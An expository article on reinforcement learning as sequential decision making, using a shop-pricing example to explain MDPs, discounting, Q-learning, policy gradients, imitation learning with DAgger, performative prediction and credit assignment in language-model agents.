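# Reinforcement learning as sequential decision making: specified objectives, changing environments and long-horizon feedback

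## The parts of a sequential decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that learn how to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what happens after the systems act. Researchers have used it to train programs that play board games, control robots, set prices and, more recently, write text and operate software. It addresses sequential decision problems, in which each action changes what the decision maker sees and can do next. A choice that looks good this week can turn out badly over the year, so success depends on the whole sequence of actions.

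The name "reinforcement learning" comes from psychology. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, trace it to experiments on animal learning, where "reinforcement" meant an event that makes a response more likely to recur in the same situation. They warn that the link to real animals is loose, because people who build artificial systems mostly choose methods that work well computationally. Much of the mathematics comes from 1950s control engineering and the work of the mathematician Richard Bellman.

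### Agent, environment and state

The agent is the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything that responds to them. At each step, the agent receives the state, meaning the facts about the current situation that matter for what happens next, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. A trajectory is one run of states, actions and rewards from start to end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which either specifies one action for each state or gives each possible action a probability.

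Designers usually treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. By this rule, a robot's motors and the calculation of its reward belong to the environment, even if both are inside the robot.

A shop that sets one price a week is a simple example. Its customers are either loyal or few, and its price is either high or fair.

| Customers this week | Price | Profit this week | Customers next week |
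|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | High | 10 | Few |
| Loyal | Fair | 6 | Loyal |
| Few | High | 3 | Few |
| Few | Fair | 1 | Loyal |

The program that sets the price is the agent, the customers are the environment, and the week's profit is the reward.

This table becomes a complete Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field, once we add a discount factor, a number that sets how much future rewards count. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, define an MDP by its states, actions, rewards, discount factor and transition probabilities. The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the shop, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. A more realistic shop might have a 1 in 5 chance of keeping its loyal customers after charging a high price.

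"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This constrains how the designer defines the state more than it describes the world. If customers tolerated one high price and left only after two in a row, "loyal" would no longer be enough to predict next week, and the designer would have to add last week's price to the state. Often the agent's observations reveal only part of the state. A shopkeeper, for example, sees the till but has to guess at loyalty. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

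### Return, discounting and value

The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay after the next reward multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one week after the next reward, and as 8.1 if it arrives two weeks after.

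We can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the shop will still be open next week. If that chance is 0.9, the shop will trade for ten weeks on average, and in general for $1/(1-\gamma)$ weeks. This figure is a rough guide to the horizon, the number of steps over which consequences count. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process has no end. If every run ends, a designer can leave out discounting by setting $\gamma$ to 1, which is allowed by the definition in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book on training language models.

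The value of a state under a given policy is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. An action with a low reward can lead to a state with a high value. For example, when customers are few, charging a fair price earns only 1, the lowest figure in the table, but it leads to the more profitable state.

Bellman's optimality equation connects the two quantities:

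$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$. The bracket is the value of taking one particular action. Its first term, $r(s,a)$, is the expected immediate reward. The sum is the average value of the next state, weighted by the probability of each possible next state, and $\gamma$ discounts that average because it comes one step later. The $\max_a$ selects the largest value of the bracket over all actions. Because $V^*$ appears on both sides, this is a system of equations, one for each state. An agent that has the right values can compare single actions instead of endless plans, so it needs to look only one step ahead to act well over the whole horizon.

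### Three best policies for one shop

Write $L$ for the best value with loyal customers and $F$ for the best value with few. The shop's two equations are

$$L = \max(10 + \gamma F,\; 6 + \gamma L), \qquad F = \max(3 + \gamma F,\; 1 + \gamma L).$$

Inside each bracket the high price stands first and the fair price second.

A shop that always charges the high price and has few customers left could try a two-week detour, charging a fair price to bring the loyal customers back and then the high price to profit from them. The detour earns 1 and then 10, while the old policy earns 3 each week. Either way, the shop ends the second week with few customers, so later earnings don't differ. The detour is better when $1 + 10\gamma > 3 + 3\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ is above 2/7 (about 0.29). A shop with few customers should therefore win them back if $\gamma$ is above that threshold, and the best policy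 below it is always to charge the high price.

The same trick settles what to charge loyal customers. A high price followed by a fair one earns 10 and then 1 and leaves the shop with loyal customers again. Two fair prices earn 6 and 6 and leave it in the same place. Fair pricing wins when $6 + 6\gamma > 10 + \gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Between 2/7 and 0.8 the best policy alternates, high to loyal customers and fair to win them back. (A fourth policy exists, fair to loyal customers and high when they are few, but no discount factor makes it the best.)

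Starting with loyal customers, the policies have these values:

| Policy | Formula | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | $10 + 3\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | **10.75** | 13 | 37 |
| Alternating | $(10+\gamma)/(1-\gamma^2)$ | 10.6 | **14** | 57.4 |
| Always fair | $6/(1-\gamma)$ | 7.5 | 12 | **60** |

The Bellman equation confirms the last column. With a discount factor of 0.9, always charging the fair price gives $L = 60$ and $F = 55$. Charging loyal customers the high price once would give $10 + 0.9 \times 55 = 59.5$, which is less than 60. Charging the high price once when customers are few would give $3 + 0.9 \times 55 = 52.5$, which is less than 55. No single change increases the value, so the policy is optimal.

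The customers and prices are the same in every column, and so is the specified objective, the quantity the designer writes down for the system to maximise. But "maximise profit" does not determine a policy until someone fixes a horizon. If the owner leaves $\gamma$ at the software's default, that default determines how the shop treats its customers. If the owner instead plans to close in three weeks and counts every week's profit in full, the best plan with loyal customers is fair, fair, high, for a total of 22, and the right price now depends on how many weeks remain. Profit may not capture what the owner cares about over any horizon.

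### Planning and learning

All of this was planning, because the policies were calculated from a table given at the start. Klissarov and colleagues describe planning as computing with a model of the environment to produce or improve decisions, where a model is anything that predicts the next state and reward.

For problems too big to solve by hand, a planner can apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, using the current values on the right-hand side to compute new ones. If both of the shop's values start at zero and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first pass gives 10 for $L$ and 3 for $F$, the best immediate profits. The second pass gives 15 for $L$ and 10 for $F$. The fair price is already the better choice in both states on this pass, though the values need many more passes to approach 60 and 55. The method works in principle for any finite MDP, but in practice the number of states quickly becomes too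 large. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$.

An agent without a model has to learn by interaction. The pricing program starts without the information that high prices drive customers away, and can get it only by charging high prices and recording which customers return. These trials take time and can do damage, and a shop that sets prices weekly gets only 52 of them a year. Many systems combine the two approaches by learning a model from experience and planning with it.

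Klissarov and colleagues sort the learning methods into two families. Value-based methods keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state, and they improve the policy by favouring the action with the highest estimate. The best-known of them, Q-learning, corrects one estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \big]$$

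The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the state that followed. The step size $\alpha$ sets how much of the gap to close. In the shop example, every estimate starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. In week one the program charges loyal customers the high price, earns 10, and raises that estimate to 5. In week two, with few customers, it tries the high price again, earns 3, and raises that estimate to 1.5. In week three it tries the fair price and earns only 1, but the loyal customers return, and the best estimate for that state is already 5. The new estimate is $0.5 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 5) = 2.75$. After three weeks the fair price has the higher estimate when customers are few, even though it earned less immediately and the program has no model of how customers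 respond to prices.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of using the table of estimates. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explain this using REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. REINFORCE runs the policy several times and compares each return with a baseline, such as the average. It then makes the actions that led to above-baseline returns more probable and the others less so, in proportion to the difference. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a pricing program that started by tossing a coin each week would get slightly higher returns on average after fair prices, so it would gradually become more likely to choose them. Delayed rewards make this change slow and noisy. Even so, language-model training relies heavily on this approach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists policy-gradient optimisation among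 the methods common to training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check.

### Two uses of the name

"Reinforcement learning" in the narrow sense means learning in sequential problems like the shop's. The term can also cover any attempt, even in a one-step problem, to raise a score that the learner cannot differentiate. Such a learner has no formula showing how a small change in its output would change the score, so it has to try different outputs and see how they score.

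Several sources use "reinforcement learning" broadly enough to include problems without sequential decisions. Barto and Dietterich introduce the subject with someone walking around in search of a phone signal. Each reading measures the signal at the current spot but doesn't show where to go next. They introduce sequential problems only later, as an extension. A researcher's tutorial, *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL*, treats the minimisation of any loss as "stateless" reinforcement learning, with rewards for sampled candidate solutions. *reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, an essay on AI control, proposes a still broader definition that requires almost nothing beyond numerical rewards that the algorithm actually receives. Supervised learning, where the program learns from examples with the right answers attached, becomes a special case.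 The essay concedes that this is much broader than normal usage.

Barto and Dietterich would partly agree. A designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by giving higher rewards for smaller errors, although they see little reason to, since doing so makes the problem harder. There is no general way to turn a reinforcement learning task into a supervised one. A supervised learner must find a function that predicts well across all the data, while the phone user is looking for the one spot with the best signal and has no list of right answers to learn from.

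*Clarifying RL*, a commentary on the confusion over the term, points out that a loop of acting, learning and repeating describes nearly any machine learning product that a company keeps updating. This makes the wide sense of the term too loose, since it also covers one-step problems. A one-step problem has no next state, so the discount factor has no effect, no consequence arrives late, and the greedy choice is the right one, as in the shop example with $\gamma = 0$. The difficulties of long horizons arise only in the narrow sense of the term, so a warning or a success story about "reinforcement learning" is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps were involved.

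### Language models as agents

Training language models can involve both kinds of problem. In preference training, a model answers a prompt and receives a score that reflects what human or AI judges prefer. Zhang and colleagues call this a degenerate MDP because the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the only action, and the episode ends after that action, giving a horizon of 1. They contrast it with agentic reinforcement learning, where the model acts many times in an environment that responds to its actions, such as when it searches the web or edits and runs code.

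When a model repairs a faulty program, the full state includes every file on the machine, but the model sees only part of it. *Agent Lightning* (2025), which describes a training framework for such agents, therefore treats the model's input text as an observation and the entire output of one model call as a single action. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts a whole tool call as one action, but treats the full record of past observations and actions as the state. This is reasonable while the record is complete, because it then contains everything the agent could use to predict what comes next. It is less reasonable when the agent drops old text from its input to save room.

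The reward usually comes late. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance*, it is zero until the run ends, when it becomes a weighted sum of criteria that the designers chose beforehand. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a single reward at the end for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues also allow smaller rewards during the run, for instance when a test passes.

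*The Hitchhiker's Guide* divides the problem more finely, treating text generation as an MDP in which the model produces one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000, and the transition appends that token to the text. A judge scores the finished response. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that this formulation is compatible with treating the whole response as one action, provided the trainer distributes the reward over the tokens.

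Counting steps in calls is compatible with counting them in tokens, but the choice changes what a discount factor means. Suppose a repair takes 40 calls of 200 tokens each, with a reward of 1 at the end and $\gamma = 0.99$. If each call is a step, that reward is worth about 0.68 at the first step. If each token is a step, the run has 8,000 steps and the reward is worth about $10^{-35}$, which is effectively zero. A designer who counts in tokens therefore needs a discount factor of 1 or extremely close to it. As in the shop example, the horizon is a design decision, but here the designer can make it without noticing when choosing what counts as a step.

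### End-to-end learned controllers

The MDP does not specify how the policy works internally. A cautious owner might build the pricing program from three parts: one that estimates customer loyalty from the sales records, one that forecasts how customers will respond to each price, and a written rule that picks the price from the forecast. The owner can check each part separately, for instance by comparing the loyalty estimate with a customer survey.

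An end-to-end learned controller is a single system that maps raw inputs to actions and is trained on results, with no separately specified parts in between. For the shop, sales records would go in and a price would come out, and training would adjust everything in the middle to increase profit. Such a system may well contain something that tracks loyalty, since loyalty affects profit, but nobody specified where it is or what form it takes.

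Klissarov and colleagues survey hierarchical methods, which fall between these two designs. In these methods, a policy chooses among longer skills before it chooses individual movements. They argue that a person can follow and correct a robot that chooses "reach the stairs" far more easily than one that issues forces at its joints. The benefit depends on the skills being meaningful, and they acknowledge that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret.

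Language-model agents are near the end-to-end pole. In the set-up of *Strategy-Guided Exploration*, the same policy writes out reasoning before each action and then chooses the action, and the reward depends on whether the task succeeded. The reasoning can look like an intermediate part open to inspection, but no one has specified what it must contain or how the action must follow from it, as the shop's owner did with a loyalty estimate and a pricing rule.

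## Why a decision maker's data are not i.i.d.

In ordinary prediction, a model's error rate on held-out examples reliably estimates its error rate on future ones, provided the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each one comes separately from a single fixed source. A decision maker loses this guarantee. Suppose a bank that wants to predict loan defaults sets aside 1,000 past loans, fits a model to the rest, and counts the model's mistakes on the loans it set aside. If there are 50 mistakes, the model will be wrong on about 5% of future loans, give or take 1.4 percentage points. The bank can make this estimate without knowing how the model works, but the loans must be independent, so that chance errors average out, and future loans must come from the same source as past ones.

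The same assumption lets a learner choose safely among many models. Suppose one of $N$ candidates is perfect, and the learner picks any candidate that fits $n$ examples without a mistake. Its error rate on new examples will be at most about $\log N / n$, plus a small term that grows with the confidence required. With a million candidates and 2,000 examples, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

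An agent's data come from a different kind of source. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, write the probability of a history as a product of factors from the environment and factors from the policy. For an MDP, leaving out the rewards, it is

$$p(s_1)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The last factor links each state to the one before, so the examples are not independent. The factor $\pi$ belongs to the agent, so an agent that changes its policy also changes the source of its data.

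### Dependent examples

A shop that starts with loyal customers and charges the high price all year has 52 weekly records, but only the first describes loyal customers. Another year of the same policy would add 52 records but no information about loyal customers. If the owner tests a forecast on weeks picked at random from these records, the test is also too easy, because nearly every held-out week is identical to one in the training data.

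*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the same effect in learning from demonstrations. When the learner simply counts wrong actions, the guarantee on its error improves with more trajectories but not with longer ones.

Dependence between steps can be handled by treating each whole trajectory as one sample. If the policy stays fixed and each run starts afresh, the trajectories are i.i.d. even though the steps within them are not. For example, an owner with 50 similar branches could fit a forecast on 40 of them and test it on the other 10. This no longer works once the owner uses the forecast to change prices, because the policy is then no longer fixed.

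### A policy that picks its own examples

Suppose the owner tries each price for a single week at branches with loyal customers. A predictor fitted to these trials forecasts a profit of 10 for the high price and 6 for the fair price, and both forecasts are exactly right on held-out branches. A shop that follows the predictor charges the high price every week. It earns 10 in the first week but only 3 each week after that, because few customers remain. Over a year it makes 163, while a shop that always charges the fair price makes 312.

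The trials covered only loyal customers, and following the predictor's advice drove them away. Adding trials from weeks with few customers would correct the forecast but not the decision. The predictor would learn that the high price earns 3 in that state and the fair price 1, and it would still recommend the high price in both states. Its target is the profit of a single week, which leaves out which customers come back. The owner could make it predict the return instead, but the return depends on the prices the shop charges afterwards, so the correct prediction changes whenever the policy does.

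### Feedback on one action at a time

In supervised learning, the learner can use a label to score every possible answer. If the photograph shows a cat, then "dog" and "horse" are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward only for the action it took. Charging the high price for a week reveals the profit at that price, but not what the profit would have been at the fair price.

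An agent that always takes the action with the best estimate can therefore get stuck. Suppose the pricing program uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, starts all its estimates at zero, and happens to try the high price first in each state. Both high-price estimates rise above zero, so it never tries the fair price. Its estimate for charging the high price when it has few customers climbs to 30, which is the value of charging the high price forever. Its data are consistent with this estimate, although the best policy is worth 55 from the same state.

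The agent has to explore, which means taking actions that look worse to find out whether they are. Exploring costs the shop little. If it normally charges the fair price, it can try the high price for one week and win its customers back the next, earning 11 over the two weeks instead of 12.

Exploration can do far more harm when the environment consists of people. Gazi and colleagues contrast health apps that learn when to send prompts with an agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo. A badly timed prompt can burden users or lead them to delete the app, which ends the supply of data. The racing agent trained entirely in simulation, where crashes did no damage, and its designers fixed its policy before the races.

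Partial feedback is a problem even without long horizons. In a contextual bandit, the one-step version of the MDP, the action doesn't affect the next state and the situations can be i.i.d., but the agent still has to explore. For example, a lender that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, an agent can avoid much of this exploration by copying someone who already acts well. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning on records of what an expert did in each state. Every recorded state comes with the expert's action, so the learner doesn't have to try the alternatives. But the records contain only states that the expert's choices led to, and the clone's own choices may lead it to different ones.

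In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much harm this can do. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on a fraction $e$ of the states that the expert visits. Over $T$ steps, the clone's total loss can exceed the expert's by up to $eT^2$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because the clone has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps, since it may take the clone to states that the records don't cover. With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is the total loss from getting every step wrong.

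Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems reach this bound. The worst case is a clone that is always wrong at the first step of the expert's trajectory and right at the other 99. Its error rate is 1%, but it always goes off course immediately. If the clone instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and the first mistake ruins everything after it, it loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average, compared with one if the predictions were i.i.d.

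Suppose a program for the shop clones an owner who always charges the fair price. The owner's records contain no week with few customers. If the program mistakenly charges the high price in the first week, it reaches a state it has no examples of. If it then keeps charging the high price, it makes 163 over the year instead of 312.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

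1. The expert acts, and the learner fits a first policy to the record.
2. The learner's policy acts. The expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there, without taking control.
3. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier ones and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
4. The learner repeats steps 2 and 3 many times and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

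The labels now cover the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to, so $e$ measures its error in the states it actually visits. The loss from a mistake then depends on how well the expert could recover from it. Let $u$ be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra loss over the whole run is at most $ueT$.

In the shop, charging the high price once and then recovering costs only 1 if customers are loyal. If customers are few, it earns 3 + 1 over two weeks instead of 1 + 6, a loss of 3. So $u$ is 3, and a program with a 1% error rate loses at most 3 of the owner's 600 over 100 weeks. If mistakes are irreversible, as when a robot drives off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound returns to $eT^2$.

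DAgger also requires that some policy available to the learner do well on all the collected states, and that the number of rounds grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The fitting method must be "no-regret", meaning its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that these conditions don't guarantee performance for a finite amount of data.

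Ross and colleagues trained a controller on a human driver's laps to steer a kart in a racing game. With cloning, extra laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy often got stuck against them. The policy trained with DAgger learned to get free because earlier policies had also got stuck, and the expert had labelled those states.

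The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the learner's output affects only one part of its next input, the previous letter. DAgger identified 85.5% of characters correctly, against 83.6% for ordinary supervised training.

DAgger uses a lot of the expert's time, and *ASkDAgger* (2025) adds that it can be unsafe, because a half-trained policy is in control. *Physical AI* describes variants that need less of the expert's time. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help only in states that seem unfamiliar or risky, and in HG-DAgger the expert decides when to take over.

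### When the horizon penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues showed that much of the long-horizon penalty in the $eT^2$ bound came from the choice of training loss and how earlier work analysed it. Many researchers had concluded from the bound that cloning is inherently poor over long horizons.

The older analysis bounds the clone's average error per step by about $\log N / n$, where $N$ is now the number of candidate policies and $n$ the number of demonstrated trajectories. It then multiplies by $T$, because the mistake could come at any step. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance of any mistake in the whole trajectory. This chance is also about $\log N / n$, so they avoid the extra factor of $T$.

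Their result depends on training with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for language models. The loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the clone gave to the expert's action. The sum of these losses over a trajectory measures how probable the clone makes the expert's whole sequence of actions, so the clone is in effect fitting whole trajectories, which are i.i.d. examples. The clone and the expert also follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the clone's runs as on the expert's. This removes the problem of the clone visiting different states.

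If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed now grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$, a hundredfold reduction when $T$ is 100. If the total reward has a fixed range, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the number needed doesn't depend on the horizon.

This result requires three conditions. The candidate policies must include the expert's own. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise $\log N$ grows with $T$. The expert must be deterministic, because the $T^2$ dependence can return if the expert randomises and each step has its own reward. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning for every class of policies.

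Experiments to test the theory used clones with the same architecture as the expert, so that the first condition held. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with total reward scaled to a fixed range, the clone did no worse over longer horizons. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, the clone did worse on longer sequences, apparently because these needed a more complex policy.

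The kart experiment probably did not meet the first condition. Its controller computed the steering angle as a weighted sum of pixel colours, which is too simple to reproduce a human driver's steering.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied learners that can't represent the expert, such as a small language model learning from a large one. Even when the learner could represent a good model, next-token prediction can return a worse one, and the gap between them grows with the length of the text. They proved that any training objective that adds up separate losses for each token has this problem. A known method avoids it but takes an impractical amount of computation.

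A robot experiment suggests that the expert's corrections remain valuable in this situation. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to push objects aside and reach a target while its own arm blocked the camera. The teacher was a program, so labels were easy to collect. It saw every object's position, but the student did not, so the student couldn't always tell apart situations that called for different actions. With 26,373 labels in each case, the student succeeded 87.8% of the time when it had trained partly on states it had reached itself, and 66.7% when all the labels came from the teacher's runs.

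Continuous actions add a further difficulty, because the 2024 result relies on the clone matching the expert's action exactly, which is possible for a chess move but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the clone's error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems where small disturbances die out on their own. An error that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

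Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data, where any policy that copies the expert well will destabilise one of them. This worst-case result applies to clones with simple, smooth policies. The walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions but showed no such growth.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that don't require going back to the expert. In action chunking, the clone commits to several actions at a time without checking the state in between, which works if the system is stable without feedback. In noise injection, the experimenter adds small random disturbances while the expert is acting, which works if the expert can recover from them. Like DAgger, noise injection gives the learner examples of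 how to get back on course, but it collects them in advance.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A model that only makes predictions can still change the outcomes, because people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

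Suppose the default rate is 6% plus 0.4 times the rate the bank predicts. A bank that starts by predicting 6% observes 8.4%. It retrains, predicts 8.4%, and observes 9.36%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 10%, where they match the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable because it best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining gives back the same model. If the multiplier were 1.2, each round of retraining would widen the gap between prediction and outcome by a fifth.

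Their general condition for retraining to settle is

$$\frac{k\,b}{m} < 1$$

Here $k$ limits how far the data shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The smoothness $b$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and $m$ is the loss's minimum curvature, which measures how tightly the data determine a single best model. For the bank's squared error, $b$ and $m$ are equal, so the condition is that the multiplier is below 1. When the general condition fails, retraining may never settle on a model.

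A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In another of their examples, a forecast affects a biased coin. If the chance of heads is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast, a forecast of 75% is stable and exactly right. But a forecast of 83% has a lower squared error, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because a more biased coin is easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst possible model, even though the condition for convergence holds.

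Decisions based on a cutoff break the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can move someone across the cutoff and greatly change the outcome. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In the simplest case of this kind, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster that retrains on the latest data alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single stable forecast exists.

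Their solution is to retrain on all the data collected so far with a no-regret method, keep every model this produces, and pick one at random for each use. This mixture becomes stable on average as the number of rounds grows, no matter how people respond. In the alternating example, its forecasts approach one half, which is also the most accurate answer. DAgger's guarantee has the same form and also holds for a policy picked at random from all the rounds.

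Accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a model has not influenced the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that influence outcomes and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the truth.

The basic model of performative prediction is simpler than the shop example because it has no state. Deploying the same predictor twice produces the same distribution of data both times, whereas the shop's high price earns 10 one week and 3 the next. The model also leaves out environments that change for reasons unrelated to the predictor.

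### Reinforcement learning as supervised learning on better data

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, argue that reinforcement learning is closer to supervised learning than it looks, because many of its algorithms alternate between finding good data and training a policy to imitate it. A simple version runs a noisy copy of the current policy, keeps the 10% of runs with the highest return, fits a new policy to them, and repeats.

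A lower bound on the logarithm of the expected return supports this. The bound depends on both the policy and the data. Changing the policy to improve the bound while the data stay fixed is exactly behaviour cloning. To improve it with the policy fixed, the data must favour high-return trajectories that the current policy could plausibly have produced.

The recasting keeps the practical strengths of supervised learning, which is usually more stable than other ways of training a policy. It can also use failed runs. A robot that misses its target has still reached some other place, so its trajectory correctly demonstrates how to get there. Eysenbach and colleagues report that a robot can learn to reach goals from scratch, without an expert, by relabelling each run with the place it reached and then cloning the relabelled runs.

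But it doesn't restore the i.i.d. guarantee. Error on held-out runs measures how well the new policy copies the selected data, but the aim is high returns on the policy's own runs, which will differ from the selected ones. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds of supervised learning may be less stable than a single round on fixed data.

Selecting the best runs can also reward luck. Suppose the shop has a 1 in 5 chance of keeping its loyal customers after charging them the high price, and the program learns from two-week runs that start with loyal customers and random prices. The best result is 20, from charging the high price twice and keeping the loyal customers in between, which happens in 5% of runs. A program that imitates only the top 5% of runs will learn to charge the high price twice. That earns 14.4 on average, while a fair price followed by a high one earns 16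 every time. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether reweighting the data biases learning.

These methods also don't solve the problem of exploration. If the program has only charged the high price, the top 10% of its runs are high-price runs too, and the program can't learn from cloning them what the fair price would have earned.

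## How delayed feedback limits what can be learned

A program that imitates its best runs copies everything in them, including actions that made no difference or did harm. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later result. It gets harder as more actions come between a decision and its reward.

Suppose the shop's accountant reports only the total profit at the end of the year, and the pricing program has to learn from that total and its own record of 52 weeks of customers and prices. This is outcome supervision, or feedback on the final result only. Reporting profits every week would be process supervision, or feedback on each step.

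### One result for every action

After each run, the REINFORCE algorithm moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$(R-b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the change that would make one of the run's actions more probable. The bracket, which is the return $R$ minus the baseline $b$, multiplies every term equally. If the year's return is above the baseline, the update therefore makes all 52 prices more probable, and if it is below, the update makes them all less probable. Subtracting the baseline doesn't distinguish the good actions in a run from the bad ones.

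This makes the updates noisy. If the program tosses a coin for every price and starts with loyal customers, its yearly profit averages 263, with a standard deviation of about 11. Charging the fair price in week 20, for example, loses 3 on average that week and gains 6 the next, raising the yearly total by 3. To measure that increase with a standard error half its size, the owner needs about 225 year-long runs. With weekly profits, the program could score the price by the profits of weeks 20 and 21 alone, and about 21 runs would be enough.

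The shop is an easy case because the same two states recur, so the program can pool what it learns from all 52 weeks. An agent that repairs software rarely meets the same situation twice. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per software repair and received a single pass-or-fail result for each. If the repair fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one.

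That estimate is too pessimistic when only a few turns matter, because it treats every turn as an equal source of noise. Zhang similarly explains why outcome-only training succeeds on mathematics, where an answer can run to thousands of tokens but contains few critical decisions.

### Passing results backwards

A learned value function, often called a critic, gives the agent something to compare each step with. If $V(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from state $s$, the surprise at step $t$ is

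$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for that step. With an accurate critic, a blunder at turn 3 appears as a fall in value at turn 3, and the agent's later actions are compared with the poorer position it is now in.

The critic learns by passing information back from later states to earlier ones. Suppose a ten-step task pays a reward only at the end and all estimates start at zero. The first success raises the estimate for the last state only. The second raises the estimate for the state before it, and the first state's estimate doesn't change until the tenth success. The pricing program's Q-learning credited the fair price in its third week in the same way.

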